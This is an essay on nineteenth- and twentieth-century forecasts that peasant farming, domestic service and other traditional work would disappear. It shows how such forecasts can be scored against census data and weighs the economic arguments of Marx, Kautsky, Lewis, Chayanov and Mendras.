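# Predictions that traditional kinds of work would disappear, and what happened to them

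## What the forecasts said and how to score them

Since the middle of the nineteenth century, economists, sociologists and political writers have forecast that particular kinds of work would disappear. They usually expected large producers to undercut small ones or machines to take over the task. Marx and Engels predicted in *The Communist Manifesto* (1848) that handicraftsmen and small shopkeepers would gradually sink into the class of wage workers. Engels foresaw the "inevitable doom" of the small peasant in *The Peasant Question in France and Germany* (1894). The American trade unionist Sarah Green told an international meeting in 1923 that electricity could now do the washing, and the sociologist Lewis Coser argued in 1972 that the servant's role was becoming obsolete. Both appear in *Never Obsolete* (2023), a history of paid household work in the United States. The American philosopher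 and activist Angela Davis suggested in *The Approaching Obsolescence of Housework* (1981) that each woman's private duty to cook and clean might be nearing its end. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten.

These are structural forecasts, which concern the lasting make-up of an economy (who does what work) rather than its ups and downs. A disappearance forecast is a structural forecast that a kind of work will vanish, or shrink to a remnant, because of economic or technical change. A forecast that unemployment will rise next year can be checked next year, but a structural forecast may take decades to check, and by then people often disagree about what the forecaster predicted.

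### What a forecast needs before anyone can score it

To be scored, a forecast needs an activity, a place, a deadline, a measure and a stated cause. *Domestic Servants in the United States, 1900-1940*, by the economist George Stigler (1946), supplied all five in a single sentence. After mocking earlier predictions that servants would disappear, Stigler forecast that their number in America would gradually decline after a postwar expansion, until perhaps a million remained "a generation hence". He based this on past employment trends and the likely development of household technology. "A generation" is a little loose, but a reader in the 1970s could have checked the forecast against the census.

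Engels's forecast is much harder to check. He named the activity and the cause, writing that large-scale capitalist production would run over the small farm "as a train runs over a pushcart". But he did not say when this would happen or how few small farms would have to be left for the forecast to be right, so a defender can always say that it will still come true.

Place matters because the same forecast can describe something that has already happened in one country and be false in another. Engels noted that big estates had already displaced the self-supporting peasant in Great Britain and were doing so in Prussia east of the Elbe, while the peasant remained essential from Ireland to Sicily. Britain cannot count as a success for the forecast, because the displacement there came first.

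Scoring a forecast also requires a definition of the activity. In 1994 the historian Eric Hobsbawm wrote of "the death of the peasantry" and said that the Middle Ages had ended in the 1950s for 80 per cent of humanity. But he excepted sub-Saharan Africa, China, and South and continental South-east Asia, which held half the world's people. Henry Bernstein (2003), in *Farewells to the Peasantry*, calls this accounting idiosyncratic and the death "somewhat exaggerated". His more basic objection is that most of the people whom scholars call peasants also trade, work for wages, or send someone to town, so whether the peasantry survives depends on whether their households still count as part of it.

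The choice of measure can reverse the answer even when everyone uses the same data. *Exploring Alternative Farm Definitions* (O'Donoghue, Hoppe and colleagues, 2009), written for the US Department of Agriculture, analysed a 2006 survey of American farms. Three quarters of the farms sold less than $50,000 of produce each, and together they accounted for under 6 per cent of sales. Fewer than a tenth of the farms produced more than three quarters of the total. Family farms made up 97 per cent of all farms and 89 per cent of those selling half a million dollars or more. The same survey therefore shows that small farms dominated by number, that large farms dominated by sales, and that the family farm had survived.

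The cause of a decline matters when scoring a forecast, because people reuse the forecast's reasoning in the next one. A village can lose its small farmers because big estates ruin them or because factory wages draw them away. The farm census looks the same in both cases, but only the first supports Engels's reasoning.

### Four outcomes that all pass for "disappearing"

People say a kind of work is disappearing when its share of employment falls, its headcount falls, its form changes, or somebody else starts doing it. These changes can happen together, but none implies the others.

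The most common confusion, and the easiest to clear up, is between share and headcount. Suppose a country has 50 million workers and 40 per cent of them farm, which makes 20 million farmers. A generation later it has 100 million workers and 20 per cent of them farm. The share has halved, but there are still 20 million farmers. Headcount is the share multiplied by total employment, so it falls only when the share shrinks faster than the workforce grows. If the workforce grows by 2 per cent a year, an activity can lose half its share in 35 years with no fall in headcount.

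In a real example from Stigler's own table, the number of American servants rose by about a third, from 1.65 million in 1900 to 2.22 million in 1940. Over the same years, servants fell from 8.0 to 5.9 per cent of everyone doing household work, a total that includes unpaid women at home. Domestic service was therefore shrinking relative to the number of homes to clean, even though it employed more people.

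A change in the form of work is harder to see in the figures. The historian Selina Todd argues in *Domestic Service and Class Relations in Britain, 1900-1950* that part-time cleaners replaced live-in housemaids and that service never disappeared, although the press was already announcing its disappearance in the 1920s. Similarly, in the United States, three fifths of private household jobs took up a day or less per week by 1965, according to *Never Obsolete*. Coser's article was about the live-in servant, whose whole personality the family tried to absorb, and he expected part-time housework and specialised cleaning services to take that servant's place. Scoring the article as a forecast that paid housework would end would therefore test a claim he did not make.

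In the fourth case the function moves between the household and paid work. As Davis recounts, American women in the colonial period spun yarn and made bread, candles and soap at home; by the end of the nineteenth century factories made the soap, and city women bought their bread. People ate as much bread as before, but baking had become paid work. Such a move usually eliminates most of the labour. If 5,000 households each bake for four hours a week, that takes 20,000 hours. A bakery with 20 workers on 50-hour weeks might supply them all in 1,000. Time diaries would show that baking had nearly disappeared, while an employment survey would show 20 new jobs. The function can also move from paid work to the household, as when a family replaces its maid with a washing machine and does the laundry itself in the evenings.

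### Traps in the counts

Even a well-phrased forecast can be scored wrongly, because statisticians change what they count. Between 2007 and 2010 the number of German farms fell by 21,000, or 6.5 per cent, when the same limits are applied to both years. The recorded number fell by a fifth, from 374,500 to 300,700, mainly because the statistics office had raised its limits, the main one from 2 hectares to 5, to spare small farms the paperwork. According to Statistisches Bundesamt's *Wer produziert unsere Nahrungsmittel?* (2011), the higher limits alone removed about 52,900 farms, which together held only about 1 per cent of the land and livestock. Since 1999 a German household with under 2 hectares has been counted only if it keeps enough animals or grows special crops, so the German figures miss most smallholders.

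American definitions of a farm have changed even more. South Dakota State University (2009) counted nine changes between 1850 and 1974. In 1850 a farm was any place that sold $100 of produce; in 1870 it needed $500 of sales or more than three acres; in 1900 it needed the full working time of at least one person, whatever its size. Under the present rule, which dates from the mid-1970s, a farm is any place that sells, or normally could sell, $1,000 of produce. Because potential sales count, four acres of corn, one milk cow or five horses were enough to qualify in 2006. O'Donoghue and colleagues estimated that some 440,000 farms, more than one in five, actually sold less than $1,000 that year. A quarter of these qualified as horse farms.

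The $1,000 threshold has stayed the same while prices have risen, so smaller and smaller places count as farms. That may partly explain why the number of small farms stopped falling. According to USDA's *American Farms*, farms of under 50 acres fell from 2.7 million in 1935 to about half a million in 1974, then hovered between 540,000 and 640,000. The decline stopped at about the time the present definition was introduced. Small farming may really have steadied, but that series alone can't show whether it did. Counts of farmers have the same problem. According to Choices' *How the USDA Changed the Way Women Farmers Are Counted*, the 2017 farm census allows almost no accurate comparison of the number of women farming.

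How many occupations have disappeared depends on how finely the list divides work. *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) examined what became of the 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census. Automation had eliminated one, the elevator operator. Another 32 vanished for lack of demand and five through technical obsolescence, according to Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950*. The World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated* (2017) gives boardinghouse keepers and telegraph operators as examples. If the census had put telegraph operators under a broad heading for communications workers, their occupation would still be on the list. A title can also outlast most of its holders or most of its original tasks, and the census may drop a title while some people still do the work.

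Stigler found no category for domestic servants in any census before 1940 and had to assemble one from laundresses, cooks, untrained nurses and "other servants". He left out housekeepers because enumerators kept recording housewives as paid housekeepers, against their instructions. In 1910 the Census Bureau emphatically told enumerators to find out every person's occupation, but in 1920 it dropped the emphasis. The recorded number of servants fell by a fifth between the two censuses, and neither Stigler nor the Bureau believed the drop was entirely real. For 1930, Stigler estimated about 2 million servants and another statistician, Alba Edwards, estimated 2.5 million. The gap between these two careful counts is half the size of the million that Stigler forecast.

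Employment figures leave out household production entirely and count informal employment only in part. *Never Obsolete* describes women who combined household jobs with other earnings and often did not define themselves as household workers. The undercount is largest for the activities that people expect to disappear, which makes those activities look closer to disappearing than they are. The American definition of a farm has the opposite effect, because it includes places that do hardly any farming.

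### Forecasts, programmes and possibilities

Some famous "predictions" are policy goals or statements of technical possibility rather than forecasts. For example, a party or ministry may want an activity to end, or an engineer may point out that a machine could do the work.

Engels separated forecast from policy. He wrote that his party foresaw the small peasant's doom but had no mission to hasten it. Once in power, it would not expropriate small farmers by force and would draw them into co-operatives by example and public aid. Farm sizes that result from government policy are therefore poor evidence for a forecast that large farms would outcompete small ones. In 2010 the average farm in eastern Germany had 226 hectares, against 32 in Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg, but Statistisches Bundesamt traces the eastern pattern to the collective and state farms that East Germany set up for political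 and social ends.

Davis's chapter contains all three kinds of statement. It describes the possibility that teams of trained workers with advanced machinery could clean homes quickly. It makes a hedged forecast that private housework may be approaching obsolescence. It also sets out a programme, in which abolishing private housework is a strategic goal of women's liberation. Davis explains that the possibility might not be realised because industrialised housework would need large subsidies and capitalists have little interest in work that yields little profit.

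A technology can exist for decades before people accept it. According to Fox News, the automatic elevator dates from 1900, but Americans took another five decades to feel comfortable riding in one. Hinton's remark about radiologists is likewise about what technology can do. He predicted that software would read scans better, but predicting the number of radiologists from that takes further assumptions about what else radiologists do and who would trust the software.

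### Five verdicts

Suppose someone predicted in 1900 that "by 1950 hand weaving will have shrunk to a remnant in countries A and B." Each country starts with 1 million weavers in a workforce of 10 million.

| Verdict | What it means | What the records might show |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The headcount fell as forecast, in the place named, by the deadline | 20,000 weavers left in each country in 1950 |
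| Right on share only | The employment share collapsed but the headcount did not | Still 1 million weavers in each, now 4% of 25 million workers |
| Right in some places | The forecast held in part of the area it covered | 20,000 weavers left in A, 1 million in B |
| Right in direction, wrong on date | The headcount was falling but missed the deadline by a wide margin | 600,000 in each in 1950, and 20,000 only in 1980 |
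| Wrong | Neither share nor headcount fell much, or both rose | 2 million in each, still 10% of 20 million workers |

Real forecasts are messier, so scoring them takes a few rules. A forecast with no deadline is tested against the latest available record, and the date of that record is given. A writer who implied that the end was near still counts as wrong on the date if it took several generations. Two verdicts can apply at once, as when a forecast was right in one country and right on share only in another. If the work changed form, the verdict depends on the activity the forecaster named, so the end of the live-in maid supports a forecast about live-in maids but does little to support one about paid cleaning. The cause is judged separately, because a forecaster can be right about the numbers for the wrong reason. Programmes, statements of possibility, and conditional forecasts whose condition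 was never met get no verdict. Where two reasonable ways of counting differ by more than the change in question, as they nearly do for American servants around 1930, the verdict is that the records are inconclusive.

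## The economic reasoning for and against disappearance

Most forecasts that a kind of work will disappear rest on one of three arguments: large producers undersell small ones, better-paid jobs draw people away, or a machine takes over the task. Economists have also explained why people may stay in such work even when all three arguments seem to apply.

### Large producers undersell small ones

In Marx and Engels's scale argument, a producer spreads the price of a machine over everything it helps to make, so the cost per unit falls as output rises. Suppose a threshing machine costs 200 a year to own. It adds 20 to the cost of each hectare's grain on a 10-hectare farm, but only 1 on a 200-hectare farm. Competition then pushes the price of grain down towards the large farm's costs. The small farmer gets the same price for grain that costs more to grow, so he eats less, then borrows, then sells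 his land and looks for paid work. The buyer's farm grows, and the people who have lost their farms compete for jobs, which holds wages down. For craftsmen, *The Communist Manifesto* added a second cause, which is that new methods of production make their skill worthless.

In 1899 the German Marxist Karl Kautsky described in detail the advantages of large farms over small ones. According to the British Marxist Tony Cliff, in *Marxism and the collectivisation of agriculture*, Kautsky noted that a large farm loses less land to boundaries, runs its own repair shop and employs specialists. It can keep cows for milk alone, while a small farmer uses one cow for milking, pulling and breeding. Kautsky thought the large farm's advantage was greatest in trade, because the small farmer buys and sells many different things, knows little about the market and often owes money to the trader who buys his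 crop.

Kautsky also saw why farming might not develop as industry had. A shoe manufacturer can build a factory without first buying out the shoemakers, but a farmer who wants to expand needs the neighbours' fields, and the neighbours may refuse to sell. Large farms also recruited labourers from small farmers' families, so they would run short of labourers if they bought up every small farm. Some landowners gave labourers plots to keep them nearby.

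Lenin made the argument harder to test by defining the "elimination" of small farms to include a slow ruin that could last for decades, in which the farmer overworks, sinks into debt and feeds his cattle badly. Under that definition, millions of surviving small farmers can count as evidence that small farming is being eliminated if they live in these conditions.

### Better-paid work draws people away

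The St Lucian economist W. Arthur Lewis (1954), in *Economic Development with Unlimited Supplies of Labour*, explained why traditional work could decline even if no one were ruined. Kirkpatrick and Barrientos (2004), in *The Lewis Model After Fifty Years*, credit the article with helping to establish development economics as a discipline. Lewis divided a poor and crowded economy into two sectors. The capitalist sector uses machinery, buildings and other capital that people can produce more of, and usually hires workers for profit. The subsistence sector does not use such capital.

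The model depends on the way families share food. Suppose five people on a small plot harvest 1,000 and take 200 each. If one leaves, the other four work a little harder and harvest 980. The one who left was adding only 20 to the harvest but eating 200, so would not have left for a wage below 200. Because there are many families like this one, a factory can hire as many villagers as it wants at slightly more than 200. Its owners keep hiring until an extra worker adds no more than the wage, and they invest the profit in more machinery, which makes further hiring worthwhile at the same wage. This continues until the surplus workers run out. *Lewis Model of Economic Development* (St John, 2025) explains that wages then rise in both sectors and profits grow more slowly.

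Lewis found surplus workers outside farming as well. He counted dockers waiting for casual work, petty traders who made a few sales a day, and office messengers with almost nothing to do. In Barbados, 16 per cent of the population was in domestic service, which he attributed to a code that expected anyone with money to employ others. He also included women at home, since workshops and mills could grind grain and make cloth with far less labour than households needed. The same process might therefore shrink peasant farming, petty trade, domestic service and household production.

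Marx had argued that machinery and competition keep adding to a "reserve army" of the unemployed. Lewis rejected this on empirical grounds, because he thought past investment had clearly made the reserve army smaller. But he also thought plantation owners often forced peasants off their land. Peasant earnings set the wage that plantations had to pay, so the owners gained from keeping peasants poor.

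Even when the model works exactly as described, the number of traditional workers can rise for a long time. Development cuts death rates quickly, while any fall in birth rates comes later, so the workforce grows. Suppose a country has 10 million workers, 1 million of them in modern jobs, and that the workforce grows by 2 per cent a year and modern employment by 5 per cent. In the first year the workforce gains 200,000 people but the modern sector adds only 50,000 jobs, so 150,000 more people end up in traditional work. The number of traditional workers begins to fall only when modern jobs pass 40 per cent of the total, after about 48 years. By then their number has grown from 9 million to more than 15 million, while their share of the workforce has dropped from 90 to 60 per cent.

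The weakest premise, which Lewis stated openly, is that the people who stay behind will work harder to make up for those who leave. If they choose not to, the harvest shrinks as people leave, food becomes more expensive, and wages start to rise while the countryside is still crowded.

### A machine takes over the task

The third argument is that if a machine does a task more cheaply than a worker, an employer who keeps the worker loses customers to one who buys the machine. An occupation that consists of that task therefore disappears once the machine has spread. This argument doesn't depend on the size of firms or the supply of better jobs, and it applies to highly paid work as much as to drudgery.

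The effect of automation on employment depends partly on how much of a job the machine can do. If a machine takes over half the hours in a job, and the remaining tasks take as long as before, each worker can produce twice as much. If it takes over 90 per cent, each can produce ten times as much. While any task remains, employers still need some people, and the number depends on how much more of the product customers buy. When the machine does everything, employers need no workers, however much customers buy. Elevator operators, the one occupation on Bessen's list that automation eliminated, came close to that case, because driving the elevator was most of the job.

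To be worth buying, a machine must also save something that the user can put to other use. At the end of the nineteenth century an agricultural officer named Kirsanov had great trouble persuading peasants in the Russian province of Perm to adopt a threshing machine, although on paper it saved a good deal of money. It saved labour in winter, when the peasants had no other work, so a family that bought one earned no more than before and had to bear its depreciation.

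### Why a family can carry on where an employer closes

The Russian agricultural economist Alexander Chayanov used Kirsanov's machine as his first example of how peasants break the rules of business. He argued that ordinary economics wrongly describes farms that hire no workers. His main book appeared in Moscow in 1925 and in English as *The Theory of Peasant Economy* (Chayanov, 1966).

Suppose a farm sells 1,000 of produce a year and buys 400 of seed, fodder and other inputs. With three hired workers at 250 each, it loses 150 and closes. A family of three on the same farm pays no wages, so it has 600 to share, or 200 each, and carries on as long as its members have no better option. The family can also survive lower prices. The employer needs sales of 1,150 to break even, but a family that can live on 150 each needs only 850, about a quarter less.

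Much of the argument depends on the words "nothing better." Each member of the family earns less than the hired worker's 250, so something must keep them from all taking hired jobs. Perhaps there are too few jobs, or the jobs last only through the harvest, or the grandmother who feeds the hens could not get one. If three year-round jobs at 250 opened in the next village, the family would have good reason to leave, much as Lewis's model implies.

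In his 1924 essay *On the Theory of Non-Capitalist Economic Systems*, Chayanov argued against putting a market wage on the family's work. The family receives one income for a year's labour and cannot divide it into wages, profit and rent. It works until extra income no longer seems worth the extra effort. A household with many small children values each extra rouble more, so it works harder, which Chayanov called "self-exploitation".

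The same logic affects who gets the land. Suppose a field yields 100 after inputs and needs 40 days of work. An employer who pays 2 a day spends 80 on wages and can afford at most 20 in rent. A family with 40 idle days has no wages to pay, so it can pay 60 in rent and still be 40 better off. Chayanov cited a study by the Kiev professor V. Kosinskii, who found that peasants paid rents well above the profit a capitalist could have made on the same land. Where families behave like this, small farmers can outbid large ones, contrary to the scale argument.

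Marx described the peasant as both a capitalist who owns the farm and the worker he employs. He expected these roles to separate, so that the peasant would either begin to hire others or lose the land and work for wages. Chayanov thought this division of the peasant into two roles was artificial. *Peasants and the Art of Farming*, a recent defence of his approach, quotes his summary of the alternative: "The peasant farm continues to produce where capitalist farms stop."

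Chayanov claimed only that peasant farms would persist in many countries for the next decade, and allowed that they might one day survive only in chronicles and folk songs. He also expected merchants and banks to gain control of credit and sales while families went on doing the farming. Kautsky had already noticed that small farms endured, and put it down to overwork and poor food. They agreed about much of what small farmers did, but disagreed about whether it gave small farms a lasting advantage.

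The economist Mark Harrison made the sharpest criticism in *Chayanov and the Economics of the Russian Peasantry* (1975). Chayanov had explained inequality in the village largely by the family's age. A young couple farms little land, takes on more as the children grow up, and ends with a large farm that the children divide. Harrison questioned how the young couple could afford to expand. In a 1910 survey of 101 farms in Kharkov province, which Chayanov had analysed, the smallest farms saved almost nothing and the largest saved about a quarter of their income. Small farms also tended to pay higher rents and get lower yields on rented land. The larger farms were richer per head, so many families with small farms may have been poor rather than young.

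The same survey casts doubt on the idea of a village without employers. Hired labour made up only 5.5 per cent of working time, which Chayanov took as support for his view. But Harrison pointed out that 91 per cent of the smallest farms sold labour, compared with 14 per cent of the largest, and that 77 per cent of the largest hired it. He also doubted that families chose to be idle. A poor family without a horse or enough land may stop working because another day would produce very little, and nobody can measure how much it wanted to work separately from how much it did.

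Harrison's objection about rent applies to the field in the example. The family gains 40 from renting it, but 40 days of work for wages at 2 a day would have earned 80. Renting makes sense only if that work was unavailable, or if one more worker would have driven the wage down. So Chayanov's mechanism is strongest where jobs are scarce, and growth can end that scarcity.

In *Chayanov Message*, the sociologist Teodor Shanin (1986) reviewed which ideas later researchers had kept and which they had discarded. Most data from Russia, and later from poorer countries, did not support the formula that balances a family's needs against its toil. The point about family labour had much stronger support. Shanin wrote that peasant farms often survive for years on what an accountant would record as a loss.

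### Hired work is hard to supervise on a farm

Farm workers are also harder to supervise than factory workers. A foreman in a weaving shed can see thirty people at once, and a broken thread shows within minutes. Farm workers are spread across fields, and their tasks change with the season. If a hired hand sows carelessly in April, the crop comes up thin in summer, and by then nobody can tell whether the sowing or the weather was to blame. The employer must pay for more supervisors or accept worse work. People who live off the harvest have a reason to sow carefully even when nobody is watching. Cliff notes that Kautsky listed the cost of supervision among the obstacles to large farms, along with the expense of hauling manure, seed and crops over long distances.

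The American agricultural economist John Brewster explained in 1950 why machines need not turn farms into factories. In a factory, machines allow people to carry out every stage at once, one spinning while another weaves, so each worker can specialise and somebody has to co-ordinate them. On a farm, the stages are months apart because crops take time to grow, so the same person can drive the plough in spring and the harvester in autumn. Mechanisation then lets a family work more land without hiring anyone.

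In *The Nature of the Farm* (1998), Douglas Allen and Dean Lueck describe a trade-off between company and family farming. A company can use specialists and raise capital more cheaply, but a family has a stronger incentive to work well because it bears the full result of its own effort. Seasonal work reduces the company's advantage, because a harvesting specialist has no work for most of the year. Allen and Lueck therefore expected companies to take over where producers can shield the work from the seasons, as in poultry sheds and cattle feedlots.

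This reasoning suggests that family farms can survive, but it gives little reason to expect that smallholders will. A family with a combine harvester may work land that once supported fifty households, and the census will still count its farm as a family farm. The case for smallholdings depends more on cheap labour. The economist Michael Lipton (2006), in *Can Small Farmers Survive, Prosper, or be the Key Channel to Cut Mass Poverty?*, argued that poor countries with many workers and little capital should favour small farms, because these countries need growth that creates a lot of work. That advantage should weaken as wages rise. Lipton noted that in rich countries farms kept getting larger and farm employment kept falling despite heavy government support.

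### When cheaper output means more jobs

The task argument leaves out how customers respond to lower prices. When a machine makes a product cheaper, people may buy more of it, and making the extra output takes labour. Whether jobs rise or fall depends on demand elasticity, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent.

Let output per worker rise to A times its old level, so that A is 2 when it doubles. Assume that wages stay the same, that the price falls in proportion to the labour needed, and that the elasticity e stays constant. The price falls to 1/A of its old level, and customers buy A^e times as much. Each worker now makes A times as much, so the number of workers needed changes by a factor of

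A^e ÷ A = A^(e−1).

Suppose 100 weavers each make one piece of cloth a day, and a better loom doubles each weaver's output and halves the price. If the price elasticity of demand, e, is 1.5, customers buy 283 pieces, which takes 141 weavers. If e is 0.5, they buy 141 pieces, which takes 71 weavers. If e is exactly 1, the number of weavers stays at 100. The plain task argument amounts to assuming that e is zero, so that customers still buy 100 pieces and 50 weavers lose their jobs.

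The effect on jobs depends heavily on how far the price falls. Suppose weavers' wages are only 40 per cent of the price of cloth and yarn makes up the rest. Doubling output per weaver then cuts the price by 20 per cent instead of half. With e at 1.5, customers buy 140 pieces and employment falls by 30 per cent, whereas the same elasticity raised employment by 41 per cent when the price halved. To keep all 100 weavers, e would have to be above 3. If the mill owner keeps the price unchanged and takes the saving as profit, customers have no reason to buy more, and half the weavers lose their jobs.

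Elasticity is also unlikely to stay constant. When cloth is expensive, most people own little of it, and a lower price brings in many buyers. Once most people have enough clothes, further price cuts increase sales much less. Suppose output per worker doubles three times, and e is 1.5 for the first doubling and 0.5 for the other two. Employment goes from 100 to 141, back to 100, and then to 71. An early forecast that weaving would disappear would have seemed wrong for a long time, but extrapolating the early growth would also have been wrong. Bessen has used this kind of reasoning to explain the rise and fall of cloth-making jobs.

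Growing incomes or population can hide the effect. If they raise demand by half over the same period, the 71 weavers left after a single doubling with e at 0.5 become 106. The formula also covers everyone in an activity, whatever tools they use, so employment in cloth can grow while hand weavers disappear. In that case, the scale argument would be correct about hand weavers but would still mislead anyone counting jobs in textiles.

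### What the records should show

A farm census alone cannot distinguish the scale argument from Lewis's. Wages don't always distinguish them either, because both Marx and Lewis expected low wages while there were plenty of spare workers. It helps to know where people went, whether they earned more there, and whether farms disappeared fastest near expanding towns or during slumps, when debts came due and other jobs were scarce.

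| Reasoning | What the records should show if it holds | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Large units take a growing share of land and output; former owners become wage workers, often after falling into debt | Small units hold or gain land for decades without special protection |
| Surplus labour | People leave where other jobs are expanding; the share falls well before the headcount; wages rise once the surplus has gone | Traditional work collapses where no better jobs have appeared |
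| Task substitution | Jobs fall soon after the machine spreads, and fall most where one task makes up the job | Jobs hold steady or grow as the machine spreads |
| Family labour | Families persist on less than the market wage, outbid employers for land, and leave when steady jobs appear | Farms with hired workers outlast family farms when prices fall |
| Supervision costs | Families go on running farms as farms grow; companies take over indoor, year-round production | Companies take over seasonal field crops as well |
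| Demand | Jobs grow while price cuts bring in many new buyers, then shrink once most people have enough | Large price cuts bring in few buyers even when most people own little of the product |

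## Peasant farming in farm censuses and village studies

These arguments can be tested over a long period in farming, because governments have counted farms since the nineteenth century and the forecasts about peasants are nearly as old. The forecasters made different predictions, and one famous text contains none.

### What the forecasters wrote, 1869 to 1994

The International Workingmen's Association, the federation of labour groups to which Marx belonged, debated land at its Basel congress in 1869. The majority had voted for common ownership the year before, but a small group who defended private smallholdings, led by the French Proudhonist Henri Tolain, insisted on reopening the question, according to the editorial commentary in Marx's *On Landed Property*. They lost again. *The Socialism of to-day* records 54 votes to 4, with 13 abstentions, for a resolution that society has the right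 to abolish private property in land and give the land to the community. The resolution did not predict how small farms would fare if nobody abolished them, so this report does not assess it as a prediction.

Engels made a forecast in 1894 but gave no date by which it would come true. Lenin came closer to a checkable claim in 1899, in *Book Review*, an article on Kautsky's *The Agrarian Question*. He wrote that capitalism's transformation of farming was "only just beginning" but "advancing rapidly", turning peasants into hired labourers and driving people from the countryside. He thought any attempt to stop this would be reactionary and would leave working people worse off.

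In *La fin des paysans* ("The end of the peasants", 1967), the French sociologist Henri Mendras wrote that the last remnants of the French peasantry would not outlive the generation of young farmers then modernising their farms. When Hobsbawm wrote of the "death of the peasantry" in 1994, he thought it had already happened outside the regions he excepted, so farm counts from that time onwards can test his claim directly.

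### The German census and Kautsky's concessions

In 1894 Engels predicted that large farms would crush small ones. Germany's farm censuses of 1882 and 1895 showed no shift of land from small farms to large, and the country's Social Democrats argued over what this meant. Eduard David thought small farms could outcompete large ones. Eduard Bernstein, who wanted the party to pursue gradual reform, took the figures as a reason to revise Marx. Kautsky, the party's leading theorist, set out to defend the forecast.

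His defence, as Lenin summarised it in 1899, was partly about measurement. A farmer who cultivates more intensively can produce more on less land, so a table of farms by area may miss a growing business. One proprietor can also buy up many holdings, which the census may still count as separate farms. Both objections were reasonable, and the American survey of 2006 showed that the number of farms is a poor guide to who produces the food.

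Kautsky explained the small farms that really had survived by the large farms' need for labourers. He thought a small farm became stable once it stopped competing with large farms and supplied them with workers instead, and he noted that landowners and capitalists often passed laws to keep small peasants on the land for this reason. The census would still list such a family as farmers, but Kautsky saw them turning into wage workers who owned a plot.

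This explanation fitted the figures, but if large farms need small farms as a source of labour, small farms won't disappear. The prediction becomes that they will depend on large farms. Lenin accepted the explanation but still predicted that small farms would disappear. He added that even peasants' children were fleeing to the towns, which he took as proof that small farming was in trouble. A follower of Lewis would read the same flight as evidence that the towns paid better.

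In his 1931 book *Bolshevism at a Deadlock*, Kautsky wrote that in 1899 he had to agree with David on some points. He accepted that the progress of large-scale farming that Marx and Engels had noticed had stopped, and that "it never really made much headway". But he had not seen small farms replacing large ones either. The proportions of large and small farms hardly moved, and any gain by one side was slow and soon reversed. The Schumacher Center for New Economics' *On Scale in Agricultural Progress* reprints the passage.

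He wrote that a small farm always did better than a large one with the same equipment and knowledge, because a peasant cares more about the harvest than a hired labourer does. Large farms could make up for this only with better equipment and knowledge. Estates had often failed to acquire them, because they had originated in conquest and had never had to win customers by being efficient. He added that farm workers had less schooling than factory workers and found it harder to organise, although modern farming in open fields demanded more independent judgement than most factory jobs.

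Kautsky sounds much less certain here than in the book that Lenin reviewed, in which the technical superiority of large farms was supposedly "beyond doubt". He was recalling his views 32 years later, in an attack on Soviet policy, and had reason to stress his doubts. The two positions are compatible, since a well-equipped large farm can outperform a badly equipped small one even if most estates are badly equipped. He did not abandon the forecast entirely. He wrote that large farms had "not yet" reached the superiority that modern technology made possible, though the phrase set no date for it.

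On Kautsky's own evidence, Engels was wrong for at least a generation. Farm numbers in most rich countries did collapse, but only from the late 1940s, and in a way that neither Engels nor Lenin described. The farms that survived grew larger while their regular hired workforce shrank. Many peasants' children became wage workers, as Lenin expected, but mostly in towns. Engels was therefore right that peasant farming in western Europe would decline, but he got the date wrong, and his explanation that large-scale capitalist production would crush small farms fits the evidence poorly.

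### France after Mendras

In 1948 Mendras chose to write his thesis on Novis, a village in the Aveyron in southern France where he had spent holidays at his grandmother's house. Two years later he did fieldwork in a Mormon village in Utah. A 2013 paper from the French Ministry of Agriculture reprints long extracts from the conclusion of *La fin des paysans*, which make clear that he had a particular kind of person in mind.

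In Mendras's account, a peasant had to be born on a piece of land to know how to treat it. He learned a delicate system of crops and animals from his elders and kept it in balance so that the soil stayed fertile. His family judged his work by its morals, and he had to turn to his nearest neighbour for help. Mendras expected the *agriculteur*, or farmer, to replace the peasant. The farmer would choose the occupation like any other, learn it at school, need capital to enter it, and specialise in one product whose market he understood. A combine harvester or a milking machine would define his business more than his land would.

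One reason Mendras gave for the change was better fertiliser, which let a farmer grow maize in the same field year after year, without rotation or livestock. The peasant's intricate system was no longer the only way to keep the soil productive. Specialising paid better but required more land per farmer, so it would both depend on and cause a mass departure from farming. Mendras wrote that anyone who had said so ten years earlier was seen as a prophet of doom, but by 1967 the young farmers themselves wanted their neighbours to leave so that they could take over the land.

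Mendras was right about the numbers. Farmers made up about a third of the French workforce after the Second World War and 3.4 per cent in 2010. Their number fell too, and in a 1984 afterword Mendras noted that France had a third as many farmers as thirty years before. He also observed that the rural population was almost as large as ever, which fitted his expectation that non-farmers would fill the countryside.

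Mendras's larger claim, that a civilisation had died, is harder to test. In 1984 he wrote of the remaining farmers and the other country people, "Neither are peasants any longer," but whether that is true depends on who counts as a peasant. He had also predicted what the new farmer would be like, and much of that can be checked. The ministry's paper describes French farming as mechanised, specialised and closely regulated, with much use of accounting, legal advice and shared machinery. The paper is a tribute by the ministry's forecasting unit and so a sympathetic source, but the features it lists are not much disputed.

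Some of Mendras's predictions were less accurate. He imagined food production as a chain of workshops, with the cowshed as one stage between the fodder and the tin of powdered milk, and expected rules about time to replace conscience as the source of discipline. Contracts have moved farming some way in that direction. By the end of the twentieth century, farmers in Europe and North America produced half or more of all farm output under contract to a buyer, according to *Family Farms Are Still Around* (Brookfield, 2008). But the people working in the cowshed were still mostly members of one family. Mendras also expected a small amount of old-fashioned farming to survive for subsistence, leisure and luxury, and named foie gras, great wines, cheese and farm-raised chickens.

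### Why family farms outlived the peasantry

In the United States, too, small farms have fared differently from family farms. The country had 6.8 million farms in 1935 and 2.1 million in 2003, while the area of farmland hardly changed. Farm Policy News' *Number of U.S. Farms Shrank by 15,000 in 2025* (2026) reports 1.87 million farms in 2025, down from 2.02 million in 2018. Over those seven years the average farm grew from 444 to 469 acres. In 2025 the number of farms fell in every sales class except the one above a million dollars, which gained 50 farms. The smallest class, with sales under $10,000, lost 8,000.

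The historical sociologist Harriet Friedmann explained why the growing farms stayed in family hands. Brookfield describes her work on the Great Plains, where family wheat farms outcompeted large farms run with hired crews between the 1880s and the 1930s. After 1920 the average family farm there had about 140 hectares and a workforce of 1.5 men, and manufacturers sold harvesting machines that suited that size. While land and credit were available, labourers left the hired crews to start their own farms. The large farms had to pay rising wages and earn a profit, while a household could do without either. Tractors then pushed out the smaller families who could not afford them.

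This is good evidence for the family-labour and supervision arguments, because the two kinds of farm grew the same crop in the same region and sold it in the same market. It also shows the limit of those arguments, since the family farm that won out had 140 hectares and a harvester, and would not have counted as a peasant household in the France Mendras studied.
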